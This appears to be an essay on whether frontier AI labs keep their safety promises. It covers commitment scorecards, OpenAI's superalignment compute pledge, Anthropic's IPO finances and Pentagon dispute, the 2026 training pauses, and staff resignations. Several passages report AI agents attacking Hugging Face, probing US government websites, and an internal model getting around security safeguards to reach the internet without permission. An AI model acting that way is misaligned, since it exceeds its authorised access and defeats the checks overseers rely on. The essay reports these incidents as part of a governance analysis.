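Because the labs have not bound themselves to slow down together, each lab's promise depends on its willingness to accept the losses from keeping it. No lab has had to leave the industry to keep its word. But the labs have made many smaller promises since 2023, and outsiders can check some of those.

### Promises outsiders can check

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had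 published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the other five averaged a little over 50%. Weight security matters a great deal for a pause, because a lab that stops work on a dangerous model achieves little if someone steals the model and continues the work.

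A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies that scored zero barely develop models. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, which would settle some of these doubts.

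Compliance with the 2024 Seoul commitments is also uneven. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and METR still lists six that have not. Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit, missed its own deadline for revising it and finished the revision in August. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. The most important Seoul promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't contain. That promise remains untested, because no signatory appears to have announced having such a model.

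OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and gave the research team four years. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported at the time, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the
team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power.

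OpenAI's 20% pledge should have become easier to keep. It covered only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the pledge would have required only 2% of the new total. A promise to stop usually becomes harder to keep, because a lab has more to give up as its models become more valuable. If OpenAI would not keep a promise that was getting easier, outsiders have some reason to doubt that it would keep one that was getting harder. Keeping easy promises is much weaker evidence that a company would keep hard ones. A company can score highly on the White House commitments by running bug bounties and publishing test results, neither of which requires it to give up a product.

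### Where the pressure comes from

Investors can most easily change a lab's behaviour when it needs their money. In 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion on terms that pushed it to restructure, and in March 2026 it announced a further $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October. It then sold another $81 billion of stock on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic could therefore pause for several months without running out of cash, and its managers would struggle to argue otherwise.

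Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a bigger constraint. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. It pays as the providers deliver the capacity. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

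Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the guaranteed payments equal four years of revenue, and the larger total equals about twelve. Anthropic can meet such bills only if it keeps growing quickly. A short pause in training wouldn't threaten that growth, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers and might earn more for a while. But a pause long enough for its models to fall behind would leave it paying for capacity it could no longer fill.

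Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. They can leave at any time. The third quarter was a mild example of how quickly they react. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames a period when its models were less impressive relative to OpenAI's.

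Public investors add a different kind of pressure, through the share price. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). These investors have few votes, but managers see the price every day, and a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody knows whether it would, because Anthropic has not yet had to report a bad quarter as a public company.

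Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offering price, which leaves the founders about $28 billion between them. The pledge only partly relieves the financial pressure against a halt. If a halt cut the share price by a tenth, the founders' charities would lose $11 billion, and a founder who cares about those charities could mind that as much as a personal loss. Employees who have pledged their own shares would face the same pressure.

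Shareholders also have a reason to want caution. Anthropic warned them that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Suppose a new model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster that wiped out the company. At a value of $1.75 trillion, the expected loss to shareholders would be $35 billion. A six-week delay that removed the danger would cost less than $8 billion at the third-quarter revenue rate, even if the company earned nothing during it, so shareholders should welcome the delay. They have much less reason to support a halt of several years, or one that mainly protects people who own no stock.

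*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling this an "ill-advised moment" for one given the work needed on safety. Staying private spares OpenAI a daily share price and quarterly results, but it will still need private investors, who can attach conditions to their money, as they did in 2024. Staying private also spares OpenAI the disclosure that a listing requires, including a prospectus. Anthropic revealed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

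### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Governments can press a lab to keep going as well as to stop. After OpenAI paused training in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing a government's demand.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic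 asked the full court to rehear the case.

According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic had not backed down by early December.

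This is the best evidence that a lab will keep a costly limit under pressure. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the same week Trump issued his order. The same managers kept one promise and dropped another, so the difference can't be due to their character.

The limits on military use were easier to keep for several reasons. They named two specific uses, and everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the wider damage from refusing could be far greater. Refusing also won Anthropic admirers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days. Most importantly, Anthropic could refuse without slowing its research. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, but the deal did not give it a technical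 lead.

The litigation could make it harder for labs to keep a promise to stop. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A lab that reserves the right to withdraw a model if it becomes too dangerous has that kind of influence. Government customers may therefore treat that right as a reason to buy from another supplier.

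### Google's weapons pledge

Google abandoned a 2018 promise not to pursue certain uses of AI. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights.

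The pledge had lasted almost seven years, and for much of that time Google had relatively little military AI business to lose by keeping it. By 2025 competitors were seeking Pentagon contracts, and keeping the pledge would have meant losing more business. Google could revise the principles itself, so it did not have to openly break its word or deny that a product was a weapon. Anthropic could have rewritten its two limits just as easily, but not as quietly, because the Pentagon had made them the subject of a public ultimatum.

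Staff also played different roles in the two cases. Employees forced Google to make its pledge but had no formal right to be consulted before Google dropped it. Preserving a pledge won through protest may take another protest, and after seven years many of the original protesters will have left.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading labs stopped some training for weeks at a time in the second half of 2026 but kept their businesses running.

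OpenAI was the first to pause, in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to tests indicating that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes an overhaul of its research and training systems.

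OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the September delay more specifically to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

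On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

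| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run for longer | Training of its latest models | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks |
| Who decided | Apparently its managers | Apparently its managers | Apparently its managers |
| Written rule | Possibly the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework | None cited | None cited |
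| Known cost | Lost training time and staff moved to safety | Lost training time | Lost training time and more than 100 staff moved |
| Outside confirmation of the pause | None published | None published | None published |

OpenAI's summer pause came closest to honouring a written exit condition, the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI acted when tests suggested that Astra might be at that level, without waiting for proof, as a cautious lab should when evidence is unclear. But smaller training exercises continued, and an embarrassing security failure had just given the company strong reason to stop anyway. Astra was on the market by October. To show that its framework had worked, OpenAI would need to demonstrate either that Astra had fallen short of the Critical level or that its safeguards were strong enough for a model that had reached it.

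An incident also makes it easier to stop. After the attack on Hugging Face, carrying on would have further damaged OpenAI's reputation, so R was unusually high in the simple rule for when a lab keeps its promise. C was unusually low because OpenAI's engineers needed to repair the systems anyway. A promise to stop has to hold in the opposite situation, when a worrying test result is still private and the model is selling well.

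Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

Neither company has published an estimate of how much its pauses harmed it, although both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI does not seem to have suffered much commercially from its first pause. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter, when the pause took place. This is only weak evidence that a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks without losing its competitive position, because customers were buying models that OpenAI had trained earlier.

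Anthropic's delay required more initiative because no scandal forced it, but its timing probably limited how much ground the company lost to competitors. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn.

Another commenter asked whether outsiders could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its chips to the next stage. A third replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were faking. That is plausible for an outright lie, but a company could give safety as the main reason for a gap that also suited its schedule without lying, and few employees would risk their jobs to dispute how much safety mattered to the decision.

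METR's six employees inside Anthropic could answer the question by checking when the company had planned to start training and what it used its chips for instead. OpenAI's assessors could do the same if their terms allowed it. Each lab could make this easier by giving an evaluator the planned start date of every large training run months ahead, so that any later delay could be measured against it.

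### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think their model slightly understates the effect.

Amodei and Lifland's group can both be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei is considering Anthropic's position against its competitors. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. Lifland's group is estimating when AI anywhere will become dangerous. During the delay, Anthropic's other research continues, other labs keep working, and researchers can use what they learn to improve the eventual training run.

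Amodei's measure is more useful for judging whether a lab will make sacrifices, and Lifland's for judging whether the world is safer. By Lifland's measure, the delay achieves very little by itself, so the main benefit must come from the safety work. If 100 people who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable spend six weeks on security and alignment, they contribute 600 weeks of labour, or almost twelve years of one person's time. Whether that is enough depends on what they fix, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

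A less conspicuous experiment at Anthropic may matter more. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was rapidly automating research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait has a bigger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new model. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days in the legislation he proposes. That would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five.

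The waiting period is also closer to a proper rule because it has a trigger, a required action and a length, and embedded evaluators could check compliance from the company's records. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and can end the experiment at any time. If it kept the rule for a year and published the start and end dates of each waiting period, outsiders would have a record of the kind of small sacrifices Schelling recommended for building trust.

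### Staff who leave

Employees can sometimes force a lab to change course when directors and regulators cannot. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. But that revolt protected the chief executive and the business. To revolt in favour of stopping, staff would have to act against their own interest in their shares and their research.

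So far, employees who object on safety grounds have mostly left one at a time. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

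The resignations may have helped bring about the pledges and delays that followed, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, the employees' open letter and growing interest in Congress. No lab has said it changed a decision because someone resigned.

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. His advice is appealing because safety researchers help a lab produce models that people will buy and make it look responsible. When they leave, the lab loses both their labour and their endorsement.

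The economist Albert Hirschman identified the main difficulty in 1970. If the members who care most about a failing organisation's quality leave first, it loses the people most likely to complain. At a lab, those people also run the tests that might show a trigger had occurred, and they could tell an evaluator where to look. If safety staff alone followed Bengio's advice, the lab could replace them with more agreeable people and continue at full speed. Losing many of its best engineers would slow it far more, but they are less likely to leave.

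A conditional threat to resign together would suit an exit promise better than scattered resignations. Several hundred researchers could announce that they will leave if their lab continues past a named threshold without publishing its safeguards. They would keep their influence until then, and managers could not dismiss the threat as one person's disillusionment. The July letter on pacing suggests that enough people might be willing to coordinate. However, they gave up almost nothing by signing it, and they could lose unvested shares by leaving. A lab could also offer more money to anyone who wavered, so some signatories would probably stay.

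### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite its withdrawal of the promise to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what the company should do instead.

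The prospectus supports part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Some of that may be ordinary legal caution. But a company that tells investors it must automate its own research to compete has given them grounds to object if it later stops for safety reasons.

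Anthropic's defenders reply that it needs revenue and a place at the frontier to have any influence. They argue that it could not study the most advanced models without building them, and that other companies have less reason to copy a lab that has fallen behind. Amodei concedes that there is a "real tension", because a lab that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. He also points out, and Amodei admits, that a company can still raise standards from second place.

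The commenter who noted OpenAI's slowdown also put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stays in the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of AI going well is about 67%. If Anthropic stops, the chance falls to 60%, so stopping looks like a mistake.

The calculation leaves out the effect that Amodei concedes. If Anthropic's presence makes every lab hurry, and so lowers each lab's chance of success by more than about seven points, the world would be better off without Anthropic. Nobody can measure that effect to within seven points. The 20-point advantage the example gives Anthropic is just as uncertain, and the company is poorly placed to judge it impartially.

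The argument from influence also becomes more persuasive to a lab as AI grows more powerful, since there is more to influence. It would therefore seem strongest when a promise to stop was supposed to apply. Anthropic could limit this by deciding in advance what it would use its influence to achieve. For example, it could name a law or joint agreement for which it would give up its lead, and set a date for reconsidering its strategy if it had obtained neither.
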